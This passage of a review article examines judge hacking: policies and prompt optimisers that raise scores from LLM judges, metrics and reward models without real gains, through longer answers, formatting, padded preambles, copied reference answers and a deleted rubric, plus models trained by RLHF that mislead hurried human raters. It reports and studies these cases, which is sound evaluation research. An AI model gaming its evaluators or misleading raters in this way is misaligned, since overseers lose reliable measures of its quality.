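| Source of reward | GPT-4's average grade | Human average grade | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
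| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |

GPT-4 graded the first two trained policies equally, while the human grades were 0.8 points apart. Training against GRM-Llama-3B raised GPT-4's grade by 0.40 and lowered the human grade by 0.66. The human grades show that this was judge hacking, which the policy achieved by writing longer answers. The reward rose with the number of words, and by step 60 the policy was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Many answers must have been cut off, which may be why the raters complained that they were incomplete as well as wordy.

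PrefBERT is the example in which training against a reward model improved answers according to human raters, and the raters' notes make the improvement believable. Li and colleagues examined 26 answers that raters had preferred to the untrained model's, and found that the trained model wrote more fluently and was better at obeying limits such as "explain in 2 sentences".

The size of the gain is much less certain. If individual grades have a standard deviation of about one point, a difference of 0.15 on 150 prompts is little more than one standard error, whereas the drop of 0.66 is nearly six. The published averages are also inconsistent. PrefBERT's policy has an overall grade of 3.36, which is lower than its grade on each of the three sets of prompts that make up the total (3.5, 3.55 and 3.6). Several of the overall percentages, such as 37.80% and 13.41%, match fractions of 82 and can't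 be fractions of 150, so the overall figures may come from fewer prompts than the paper states. In one summary of the raters' rankings, the GRM-trained policy is above the untrained model overall but below it on each of the three sets. Still, PrefBERT's policy had a higher average grade than the untrained model on all three sets, by 0.24 to 0.30 points, and the GRM-trained policy had a lower one on all three.

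The blinding was also imperfect, because the raters were authors of the paper and a 710-word answer is easy to recognise. Answers from PrefBERT's policy may have been recognisable too, since 81% of them used markdown, compared with 29% for the untrained model.

PrefBERT also had a reference answer to every training prompt, which most judges lack, much like the mathematics judges that had the answer key. A developer without reference answers can't copy the method, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the references from that of PrefBERT itself.

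### A large gain from a weak starting point

The second test gave a much stronger positive result. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for about 800 steps of reinforcement learning. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt. During training, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters graded each answer against the rubric and separately gave the answer an overall mark. Small programs checked any exact requirements in the prompt, such as a word count or a forbidden phrase. The reward combined all three results.

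Three colleagues without special expertise then compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 150 prompts from two writing benchmarks and Arena-Hard. They didn't know which model wrote which answer. Four LLMs judged the same pairs of answers.

| Majority verdict | Trained policy better | Tie | Untrained model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 76 (50.7%) | 61 (40.7%) | 13 (8.7%) |
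| Four LLM judges | 95 (63.3%) | 35 (23.3%) | 20 (13.3%) |

People declared far more ties than the LLM judges did, but when they did choose, they chose the trained policy 85% of the time (76 to 13), against 83% for the LLM judges. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a split that uneven. Counting a tie as half a win, the trained policy's win rate was 71% with people and 75% with the LLM judges. Reporting only the LLM judges' outright win rate of 63% would have exaggerated how often people noticed an improvement, but it would have given the right direction.

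On the Arena scale, 71% corresponds to about 155 points, four times the gain from the best judge in Frick's experiment. The comparison favors Weng's method, because the starting model had much more room to improve. That model has 7 billion parameters and learned by imitating a reasoning model. It followed all the instructions in only 57% of the prompts on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, and in 69% after training. Weng's team trained three stronger models with the same reward but had human raters judge only this one, the weakest of the four. They describe this check as a diagnostic rather than a definitive human evaluation.

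The programs also contributed to the result, because they reject any answer of the wrong length, however persuasive it is. The human test didn't include a policy trained without them, so nobody knows whether people would have preferred that policy by as much.

### Earlier tests on summaries and translations

Human raters were evaluating policies trained against reward models before chatbots became common. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used RLHF with PPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers could send each new policy's summaries to the raters and repeat the cycle.

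People preferred the trained policy's summaries after moderate optimisation. When the team optimised much further, the reward model kept predicting improvement, but people liked the summaries less. This result with human raters came two years before Gao and colleagues drew their curves with a gold judge. AlpacaFarm's win rate, described earlier, showed the same rise and fall on general instructions.

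In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) tested learned translation metrics with professional raters. They left the translation models unchanged and used the metrics to choose among up to 200 candidate translations of each sentence. This is a form of best-of-n selection, which isolates the effect of the metrics from the complications of training.

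The simplest method picked the candidate that scored highest on COMET-QE, a metric that predicts human ratings from the source sentence and the translation alone. The second picked the candidate with the highest weighted combination of COMET-QE, three other such metrics and the translation model's own probability. The team set the weights on separate sentences with human reference translations, so that the chosen candidates scored well on COMET, a related metric that compares a translation with a reference. The third, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, used COMET to find the candidate most similar to the other candidates. The last used the weighted combination to make a shortlist and MBR decoding to pick from it.

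Professional translators rated 300 sentences per language pair on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each translation. Stars mark ratings significantly higher than those for ordinary decoding.

| Method | English–German, large model | English–Russian, large model | English–German, small model | English–French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
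| Highest COMET-QE score | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Weighted combination | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR decoding | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Shortlist, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |

In all four settings, choosing by COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score and lowered the human rating, though for the small German model the rating fell by only 0.01. For English–Russian, the COMET score rose from 0.54 to 0.62 while the human rating fell by more than a third of a point. COMET was not a useful held-out evaluator here because it is so similar to COMET-QE.

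A second group of professionals marked individual errors in the large models' translations. In English-to-Russian translation, ordinary decoding produced 49 critical errors and selection by COMET-QE produced 80. The weighted combination produced 45 and also cut major errors from 239 to 141.

Metrics from the same family therefore made translations worse when one was used alone to choose among candidates, but improved them when the choice rested on several metrics or on agreement among the candidates. The gains were clearest for the small models, where all three more careful methods were significantly better than ordinary decoding in both language pairs. Small translation models make more mistakes that a metric can detect, so selection can improve their output more. These models were trained only for translation, with reference translations available for setting the weights, and it isn't clear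 that the results would be as good in open-ended chat.

### Raters have blind spots too

Human ratings establish what people prefer, but not always whether an answer is good, because raters have their own weaknesses as judges.

The best-known bias in human raters is a preference for longer answers. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which always favours the longer answer. On hard prompts it matched the voters' choice 60% of the time, slightly more often than the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, it picked the correct one only 46% of the time, so voters' preference for longer answers evidently doesn't come from those answers being right more often. The preference has limits, since Li's raters marked 710-word answers down heavily, but a policy whose answers grew from 190 words to 260 might gain votes for the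 length alone.

Raters can also miss errors, and training can make those errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to decide whether models' answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct. After RLHF, people accepted more of the answers, although the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems.

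These models had misled human raters, much as Zhou's policy misled its LLM judges. Their human-rated quality had improved, so anyone who had no answer key and relied on hurried raters would have recorded a success. More time or expertise should help raters, which is one reason to trust Fernandes's professional translators more than an anonymous visitor's single vote on a difficult program.

People sometimes have little or no preference between two texts. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a choice-blindness experiment that secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Ratings on an absolute scale can be just as unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a dataset in which identical content received ratings across the whole scale. If people without a firm preference vote at random, their votes pull every win rate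 towards 50% and make real gains look smaller. If they go by length or tone instead, their votes favour the policy that writes longer answers or uses the tone they like, and adding voters doesn't remove the error.

### How many comparisons it takes

Small samples mostly lead researchers to miss gains. Suppose people truly prefer a policy 55% of the time, the rate at which they chose the best policy in Frick's experiment. With 150 head-to-head votes and no ties, a standard test would detect that preference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 780 votes. With 150 votes, the true win rate must be about 61% or higher to give the same 80% chance of detection. Weng's result was far above this level. PrefBERT's result was a difference in average grades, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but that difference was also small for its sample.

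Many papers include even less human evaluation. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies image generators, reports human preferences for 30 prompts, all judged by one of its authors. With 30 votes, only a preference of about three to one or stronger would show up reliably.

Other papers have a human evaluation that tests something other than whether people prefer the trained policies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) measures how often its reward models agree with people, from 71.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version to 81.2% for the 8-billion-parameter version. It reports benchmark scores for the policies trained against those reward models. Readers could easily mistake this measure of static agreement, which appears under the heading "Human evaluation", for evidence that people preferred the policies.

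The cost of a proper test with human raters depends on how long the answers take to read. At the pace of Feng's raters, 780 comparisons would take about 95 hours, nearly two and a half working weeks for one person. Short texts cost much less to evaluate. Fernandes's translators earned $18 to $20 an hour and got through about 50 sentences in that time, so 300 sentences took around six hours and cost less than $125 per language pair.

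## How the choice of evaluator changes a reported gain

Many reported gains are based on another model's judgments. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite a count in which fewer than 8% of language-generation studies that used an LLM judge had compared its judgments with people's. Researchers can test how much a result depends on the judge by scoring the same answers with different evaluators.

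### Bigger and newer judges

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares upgrading a judge to a larger model (Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B, 14B and 32B) with upgrading it to a newer one (four successive releases of MiniMax's M2). GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro served as references. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human label.

| Test set | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
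|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (adversarial pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict (graded technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

The step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters helped most. It raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also helped on the Arena votes. After a correction for making 18 comparisons, no other single step made a significant difference on any test set. Consecutive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points.

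The smallest Qwen judge did as well as the largest on PandaLM, but no better than random guessing on LLMBar. A developer who tested it only on PandaLM would have had no reason to distrust it.

Stronger judges were also less biased by the order of the answers. Swapping the two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 12 to 15% for the MiniMax models. Even the lower rates are enough to matter when the reported gain is five points.

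Two judges with similar accuracy can still give different gains for the same policy. If each is right on 80% of pairs, they can disagree on up to 40% of them, because their mistakes may fall on different pairs. If one tends to err in favour of long answers and the other in favour of short ones, a policy that has learned to write more will show a larger gain under the first.

### Asking the same judge again

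A cheap way to steady a judge is to sample several verdicts and take the majority. If a judge is right with probability p and its errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.70 this gives 78.4%. But a judge that misreads an answer once will usually misread it again. Yang and colleagues measured this with an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the judge always repeats its mistakes. In their model, each question has its own chance of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p. As ρ rises, these chances cluster near 0 and 1. With p = 0.70, three votes give 70.4% at ρ = 0.7 and 70.0% at ρ = 0.95, so the extra votes add almost no accuracy.

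Measured correlations on LLMBar were 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

Letting two judges debate changed verdicts much more. Pairing Qwen3-1.7B with GLM-5.1 raised accuracy by 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. However, the program counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore come from replies that only became readable later, and Yang and colleagues don't attribute the gain to deliberation.

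### Scales, prompts and leniency

Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the answers and the task fixed and varied the judge's model, prompt and rating scale. Ten recent models, from gpt-oss-120b to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rated several hundred sentences for sentiment and several hundred for toxicity. The researchers converted every rating to a 1-to-7 scale and compared it with the average rating from 10 to 15 people.

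Changing only the scale moved the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. The largest shifts came from using a scale from −3 to 3, presumably because its zero looks neutral, although a harmless sentence should get −3. Without that scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points. Across all the designs, the judges' ratings differed from people's by only 0.11 points on average, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff consider most of the judges reliable in aggregate.

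For a second task, the same ten models marked 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to very hard exam questions. The judges could see the correct answers and were right 96.5% of the time. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also measured "leniency", the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Leniency was 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra, although their accuracies were similar, at 94.1% and 95.6%.

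Switching judges would change a reported score by much less than 56 points, because both judges made few errors. Over 3,600 verdicts each, the published rates imply that Gemini wrongly accepted about 208 answers and wrongly rejected 6, while Terra wrongly accepted 65 and wrongly rejected 93. Gemini would therefore overstate the share of correct answers by 5.6 points and Terra would understate it by 0.8, a difference of 6.4 points on the same answers.

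The wording of the prompt had a similar but smaller effect. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong acceptances, compared with 52.4% with a long, detailed prompt. By the same calculation, the longer prompt would lower the reported score by about 1.9 points.

These shifts matter most when comparing numbers from different papers. If a single judge scores a policy before and after training, a constant overstatement of 5.6 points cancels out. The overstatement no longer cancels out if training changes the kind of mistakes the policy makes, as when Zhou's policy learned to write wrong answers that its judge accepted more often.

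Two features of the experiment make the judges look good. Rating a sentence or comparing an answer with the correct one is easier than predicting which of two chat replies people will prefer. The researchers also treated the majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed, so the "correct" verdicts came partly from the judges. Even so, no model was best throughout. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the twelve toxicity designs and ninth in two others.

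### What the judge can see

A judge may also miss errors because it lacks the information to spot them. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the example of a system asked to use three passages to state the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It answered that the passages didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. Once it also saw the passages, one of which gave a price range per square foot, it flagged the error.

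Three researchers at the company Hosho tested three judges with and without source documents, on 1,100 claims that people had checked against those documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's success rates on good and bad items, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 56.5 to 58.7% without the documents and 77.5 to 79.5% with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the choice of judge affected accuracy far less than access to the documents did.

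A reference answer is a poor substitute for the source when many answers are acceptable. When a judge checked news summaries with only the article to compare against, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When it also had a good reference summary, it wrongly flagged 70%, apparently because it treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. Adding the reference helped on questions with a single right answer.

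Kumar and colleagues then let two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, revise their own answers using a judge's feedback. A program checked whether the answers met the exact requirements in their prompts, such as a word limit. The answers met 84% of the requirements before revision and 70% after one round of feedback from a judge that saw only the answers. The models fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements they had previously met. They met 87% when told to revise without any feedback, and 88% with feedback from a judge that saw the instructions.

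On a smaller set, the pass rate fell with each round, from 85% at the start to 73%, 71% and 68%. A judge that wasn't shown the task at all is an extreme case, but acting on feedback from a judge that was shown the user's request without its detailed requirements also lowered the pass rate, by 8 points.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. On factual questions, feedback from a judge without the source material was not clearly worse than a bare instruction to revise. On arithmetic, the bare instruction did the most harm, cutting the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%. Feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no clear benefit on these two tasks even when the model had full information about the task, while feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the answers on all three. Of the 81 predictions the researchers tested, 32 met the standard set in advance.

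Unlike training, revision leaves the models' weights unchanged. In both, a system changes its answers to satisfy a judge, and the judge's mistakes become mistakes in the answers.

### Length and other surface features

An evaluator can favour a trained model because the model has learned to produce surface features that the evaluator also rewards. Length is the most familiar example, and *A Long Way to Go* examines it.

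 That 2023 paper investigates how closely the rewards in RLHF follow the length of the answers.

A developer can estimate how much of a reward gain to expect from longer answers. Suppose training raises the average reward by 1.0 and makes answers 200 words longer. If, among the starting model's answers, every extra 100 words went with 0.4 more reward, the added length predicts a gain of 0.8, leaving 0.2 for everything else. This correction can remove too much, because some longer answers contain more useful content. Length-controlled win rates apply a similar correction to pairwise verdicts.

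Judges differ in how strongly they favour padded answers. Yang and colleagues padded answers with a stock phrase that added nothing. On their measure of bias towards the padded text, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.55 and the MiniMax judges about 0.13. If a policy had learned to pad, its measured gain would probably be much larger with Qwen3-1.7B as the judge than with the MiniMax models.

Length affects people's grades too, but differently. In Li's experiment, GPT-4 graded very long answers higher, while people graded them lower.

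### A preference for related models

LLM judges often rate their own text more highly than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, so the judges were mostly responding to the text itself. Judges may prefer text they would have been likely to write, an explanation that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work.

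The preference can extend to a judge's relatives, which matters when a large model judges a small one from the same family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures it as

family preference = win rate with the family's own judge − average win rate with the other judges

The result was +3.8 points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen, whose large model rated the small Qwen models lower than the other judges did. For comparison, the best policy in Frick's human vote gained 5 points.

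This formula doesn't separate bias from skill. If Gemma's answers really were better and Gemma's judge was best at detecting this, the difference would also be positive. *Who Judges Matters* cites work that avoids the problem by using tasks with checkable answers.

Other results on family preference also disagree. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every image-and-text judge it tested, and 9 of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models also showed a preference. If each pairing were an independent coin toss, 9 or more would come out positive about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence for a family effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores and the other judges' scores for the same answers, and found no family preference larger than 0.035 standard deviations. Family preference therefore seems to vary with the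 task and the judge, so a fixed correction for it isn't justified.

If a judge simply prefers text from its own model family, that preference tends to cancel out when a developer compares a policy with the model it was trained from, because both belong to the same family. But the preference inflates the gain if training has made the policy's writing more like the judge's.

### Training data from the judge's relatives

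A judge can favour a model even if it didn't supply the reward used in training, if the judge or a related model wrote the training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) is named after this problem and distinguishes three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the data: they can be the same model, one can be derived from the other, or they can belong to the same family. In experiments with several models and benchmarks, judges favoured student models trained on data from related models.

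Suppose a developer finetunes a small Llama model on answers written by a large Qwen model, then has another Qwen model compare it with the original Llama. The finetuned model has learned Qwen's phrasing and layout, and the original hasn't. If the judge favours that style, its preference shows up as a gain. The comparison still looks independent, because the judge and the finetuned model come from different companies. *Preference Leakage* describes this bias as harder to detect than those identified earlier. To check for it, a developer has to know where the training data came from as well as who trained the judge.

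### Noise shrinks a gain, bias can create one

Two unbiased judges can report different gains if one makes more random errors than the other. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of pairs, whichever model wrote the better answer. If two models are equally good, each still wins about half the time over many prompts. If one truly wins 65% of the time, the judge reports 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2, or 59%. Adding prompts makes that figure more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 65%. In general, an error rate e multiplies the gain above 50% by (1 − 2e).

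Bias behaves differently. Suppose a judge likes bullet points, so that when only one of two equally good answers has them, it wins 70% of the time. If both the policy and the baseline use them in 20% of answers, neither has an advantage. Now suppose the policy trains against this judge and comes to use bullet points in 90% of answers, with no change in quality. In 72% of pairs only the policy has them, in 2% only the baseline does, and the remaining 26% are even. The policy's win rate is then

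0.72 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.64

The judge's scores show a gain of 14 points when the true gain is zero. The judge had the same bias before training, but it affected the comparison only after the policy learned to produce responses that the bias favors.

Averaging several judges helps more when their errors differ more. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, averaging three judge designs that used different models cut the mean deviation from people's ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. Independent errors centred on zero would have cut it by about 42%. When the three designs used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were only 28% and 19%, so the judges had some of their error in common.

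### One model, four evaluators

The following figures are invented. A developer finetunes a small model against a judge, then has four evaluators compare the finetuned model's answers with the original model's on the same prompts.

| Evaluator | Win rate | Gain above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge | 65% | 15 points |
| A related judge from the same family | 58% | 8 points |
| An unrelated judge | 52% | 2 points |
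| People who don't know which model wrote what | 50% | 0 points |

The drop from 15 to 8 points reflects what only the training judge rewards, probably quirks of that model that the policy has learned. The drop from 8 to 2 reflects what the two related judges reward and the unrelated judge doesn't, such as a style common to their model family. The last 2 points may come from a preference that LLM judges share and people don't, or from chance. A developer who stopped at the related judge would report a gain of 8 points that people don't see. Translation researchers call this kind of problem metric interference.

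These readings assume that the judges are about equally accurate. A related judge that got 23% of pairs wrong at random would turn a real gain of 15 points into 8, even without any hacking. The developer could check for this by having every judge compare two models whose difference people have already measured. If the related judge finds the full difference, random error is unlikely to explain its lower figure for the new policy.

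The human evaluation also needs enough votes. With 150 votes, it could not rule out a true gain of 8 points, and narrowing that margin of error to 2 points requires about 2,400 votes. The judge model counts as unrelated only if no model related to it generated the training data.

### Answers written to please the judge

Like static agreement, comparisons on fixed answers can't show how a judge will behave once a policy trains against it. Yang used the same padding phrase for every judge, but a policy in training can find the wording that works best on the judge it is trained against.

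In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) used online DPO to train small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, against different judges. The judge that labelled the training pairs also supplied the win rate against the starting model. As a separate check, they measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

In the harmlessness runs, policies trained against a weak judge, DeBERTa-v3-large, often won more than 90% of comparisons, but in some runs benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. With a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B's win rates were around 50 to 60%, so a developer who looked only at win rates would have picked the weak judge.

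The damage also varied greatly from run to run. With Gemma-2B and the weak judge, benchmark accuracy fell by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14, because only some runs collapsed. Researchers who did a single run could easily have missed the problem.

Changing the judge in this experiment changed both the policy and the evaluator, so the win rates don't show how much of the difference came from each. To separate the two effects, Oh and colleagues would have needed every judge to score every policy. One judge's scores for different policies would show the effect of training, and different judges' scores for one policy would show the effect of the evaluator.

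## Case reports from development, public rankings and released products

Researchers ran the experiments described so far to look for judge hacking. The people in this section were trying to train a model, rank translation systems or improve a product, and found afterwards that they had relied on a misleading score. Their reports show that the problem also occurs when nobody is trying to produce it, in one case in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The reports can't show how often it occurs, because few people write up a run that went as expected. They also rarely establish the cause, since several things usually changed at once.

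### One run in sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in a project on teaching models to decline unanswerable questions. Su trained four models with GRPO, each with four different mixtures of rewards. In one mixture, the whole reward came from GPT-4o, which compared the policy's answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset with the reference answers. Su also used GPT-4o to track the policies' performance on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that never appeared in training.

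Fifteen of the 16 runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B trained on the HotpotQA reward alone. Its SimpleQA accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its HotpotQA accuracy rose from about 30% to 95%.

Su then checked the final policy's answers to 150 SimpleQA questions for the reference answer or its main words. Only 6.7% of the 150 answers contained either, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. GPT-4o accepted 47 answers (31.3%), 40 of which contained neither. (Su's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, but the table shows that it is a share of all 150.) The post doesn't explain why GPT-4o accepted 31% here and 95% on the training curve, but both figures are far above the true accuracy.

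A word search misses correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer, but that can't explain much of the gap, because only one of the eight answers that GPT-4o accepted from the untrained model did not contain it.

The policy had changed the layout of its answers. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had section headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times, 95 to 97% of them got the same grade every time, so a majority vote over repeated verdicts wouldn't have helped correct its mistakes.

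To test whether layout alone could affect the judge's verdicts, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullet points to the untrained model's answers without changing their content. The share accepted on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Layout probably does matter, but this test may exaggerate how much. GPT-4o may have added correct answers while reformatting, and Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer. Su also argues that the hacked policy had little to gain from reformatting because it already used the layout the judge favored most. Reformatting did lower the policy's score by 4 points on HotpotQA, but it raised the score by 10 points on SimpleQA.

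GPT-4o made these mistakes even though it was given the reference answer, and testing on new questions didn't reveal them because GPT-4o graded those answers too.

Su later switched to a five-line prompt that asks only whether two answers mean the same thing, and hasn't seen the problem since, in "many more" runs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Su doesn't say how many runs there were. If the old prompt led to hacking in 1 run in 16, a developer would need 47 clean runs in a row before the chance of getting them by luck fell below 5%. But only four of the original runs relied entirely on this reward, and if the true rate for such runs was 1 in 4, 11 clean runs would be enough.

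### Prompts written for the judge

A developer can also optimise against a judge without training a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score higher. Most of these systems reviewed contracts, and a typical run took only about five rounds of rewriting.

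In one of them, an LLM judge compared the system's reason for flagging a contract clause with a human reviewer's reason. The optimiser identified terms that the judge responded to, and rewrote the prompt so that the system began every explanation with a set preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. The prompt change alone produced the same result that Zhou's and Wang's policies had reached through training.

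However, Wahi gives no figures for precision. No test set in the report is of a size that could produce both percentages, so the rates before and after apparently come from different numbers of cases.

Some of the other failures came mainly from faulty labels and leaked answers rather than the judge's preferences. A bug in the data pipeline labelled some non-compliant contracts as compliant, so when a system correctly flagged missing tax clauses, the judge marked it wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In another case, systems with access to old result files copied the reference answers and passed all 47 cases of a test, compared with 32 once Wahi cut off their access. One case revealed the copying because its reference answer, through an authoring error, called an ordinary full stop a serious violation, which no system would have reported without copying.

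In one case, an optimiser was rewriting the prompt of a code-quality judge to bring its scores closer to reference scores, and it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the surrounding program silently recorded a 3 out of 5 each time. Because most of the reference scores were near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt.

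Wahi also shows how static agreement can mislead when a developer tunes the judge on the same examples used to measure agreement. Senior engineers had scored 15 folders of code, and after tuning, the judge matched their scores exactly on 12 of them (80%). On the full set of 54 folders, the same prompt matched only 28 (51.9%). If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

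Overfitting to the 15 folders is the obvious explanation for the drop, but some of it may come from errors in the labels for the other 39. Engineers had scored only the 15, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the rest. The 80% was also an imprecise estimate because it came from only 15 folders, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 96%.

Rewriting the judge's rubric four times, with stricter definitions and special rules, never raised agreement on the full set above its starting level of 25 folders. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 28. Wahi presents this as the campaign's one success, but a gain of three folders in a single run is weak evidence.

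Wahi's report as a whole calls for some caution. He tested one family of models, mostly on sets of fewer than 20 cases, and recommends a system he designed. The data are not public, so outsiders cannot check the numbers.

### A small translation model at the top of a ranking

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. In 2025 it ranked systems automatically and then ranked the same systems by human ratings, which makes it an unusually large test of what happens when developers optimise for the automatic evaluator.

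Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, averaged scores from five evaluators for most languages. Three were metrics trained to predict human ratings (MetricX, XCOMET and a larger version of CometKiwi), and two were LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A). The organisers warned that some teams had used the same metrics, or the judges' prompt, to train their systems or to choose among candidate translations. They hoped that averaging would limit the effect on the rankings, but noted that the trained metrics' scores tend to agree.

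*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported the human results later, in November. For most languages, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking in 15 of the 16 language pairs that also had human ratings. Its developers had trained it with GRPO, using rewards from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of one of the ranking's metrics, and from DeepSeek V3, which was given the same kind of grading prompt as the ranking's LLM judges. In the human ratings, it shared first place in only two pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far more expensive to run, was in the top group in 14.

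| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, automatic rank | Rank by people | Human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

A range of ranks means that the ratings couldn't separate the systems in it. Where there was a professional translation, it counts as an entry in the ranking.

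The model was good, though not as good as its automatic ranking suggested. In 10 of the 16 pairs, it was the best entry in the category for open models with at most 20 billion parameters. People also rated its Czech well above GPT-4.1's, at 87.1 against 80.8. The model did its intended task, unlike the policy in Liu's experiment that learned to refuse requests and also ranked high with an LLM judge.

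These results don't show how much the training against metrics helped, because the model's starting version wasn't included and its developers had also finetuned it on translations. Kocmi and colleagues say only that the choice of rewards may explain the gap between the two rankings.

### Where four of five evaluators were wrong

An average of evaluators can fail badly, as it did for Egyptian Arabic. The organisers report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Annotators scored many of these translations close to zero, but the trained metrics mostly didn't account for the requested variety.

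Each of the six systems that people scored above 50 had a lower CometKiwi score than all 12 that people scored below 50, so choosing a system at random would have been better than choosing by CometKiwi score.

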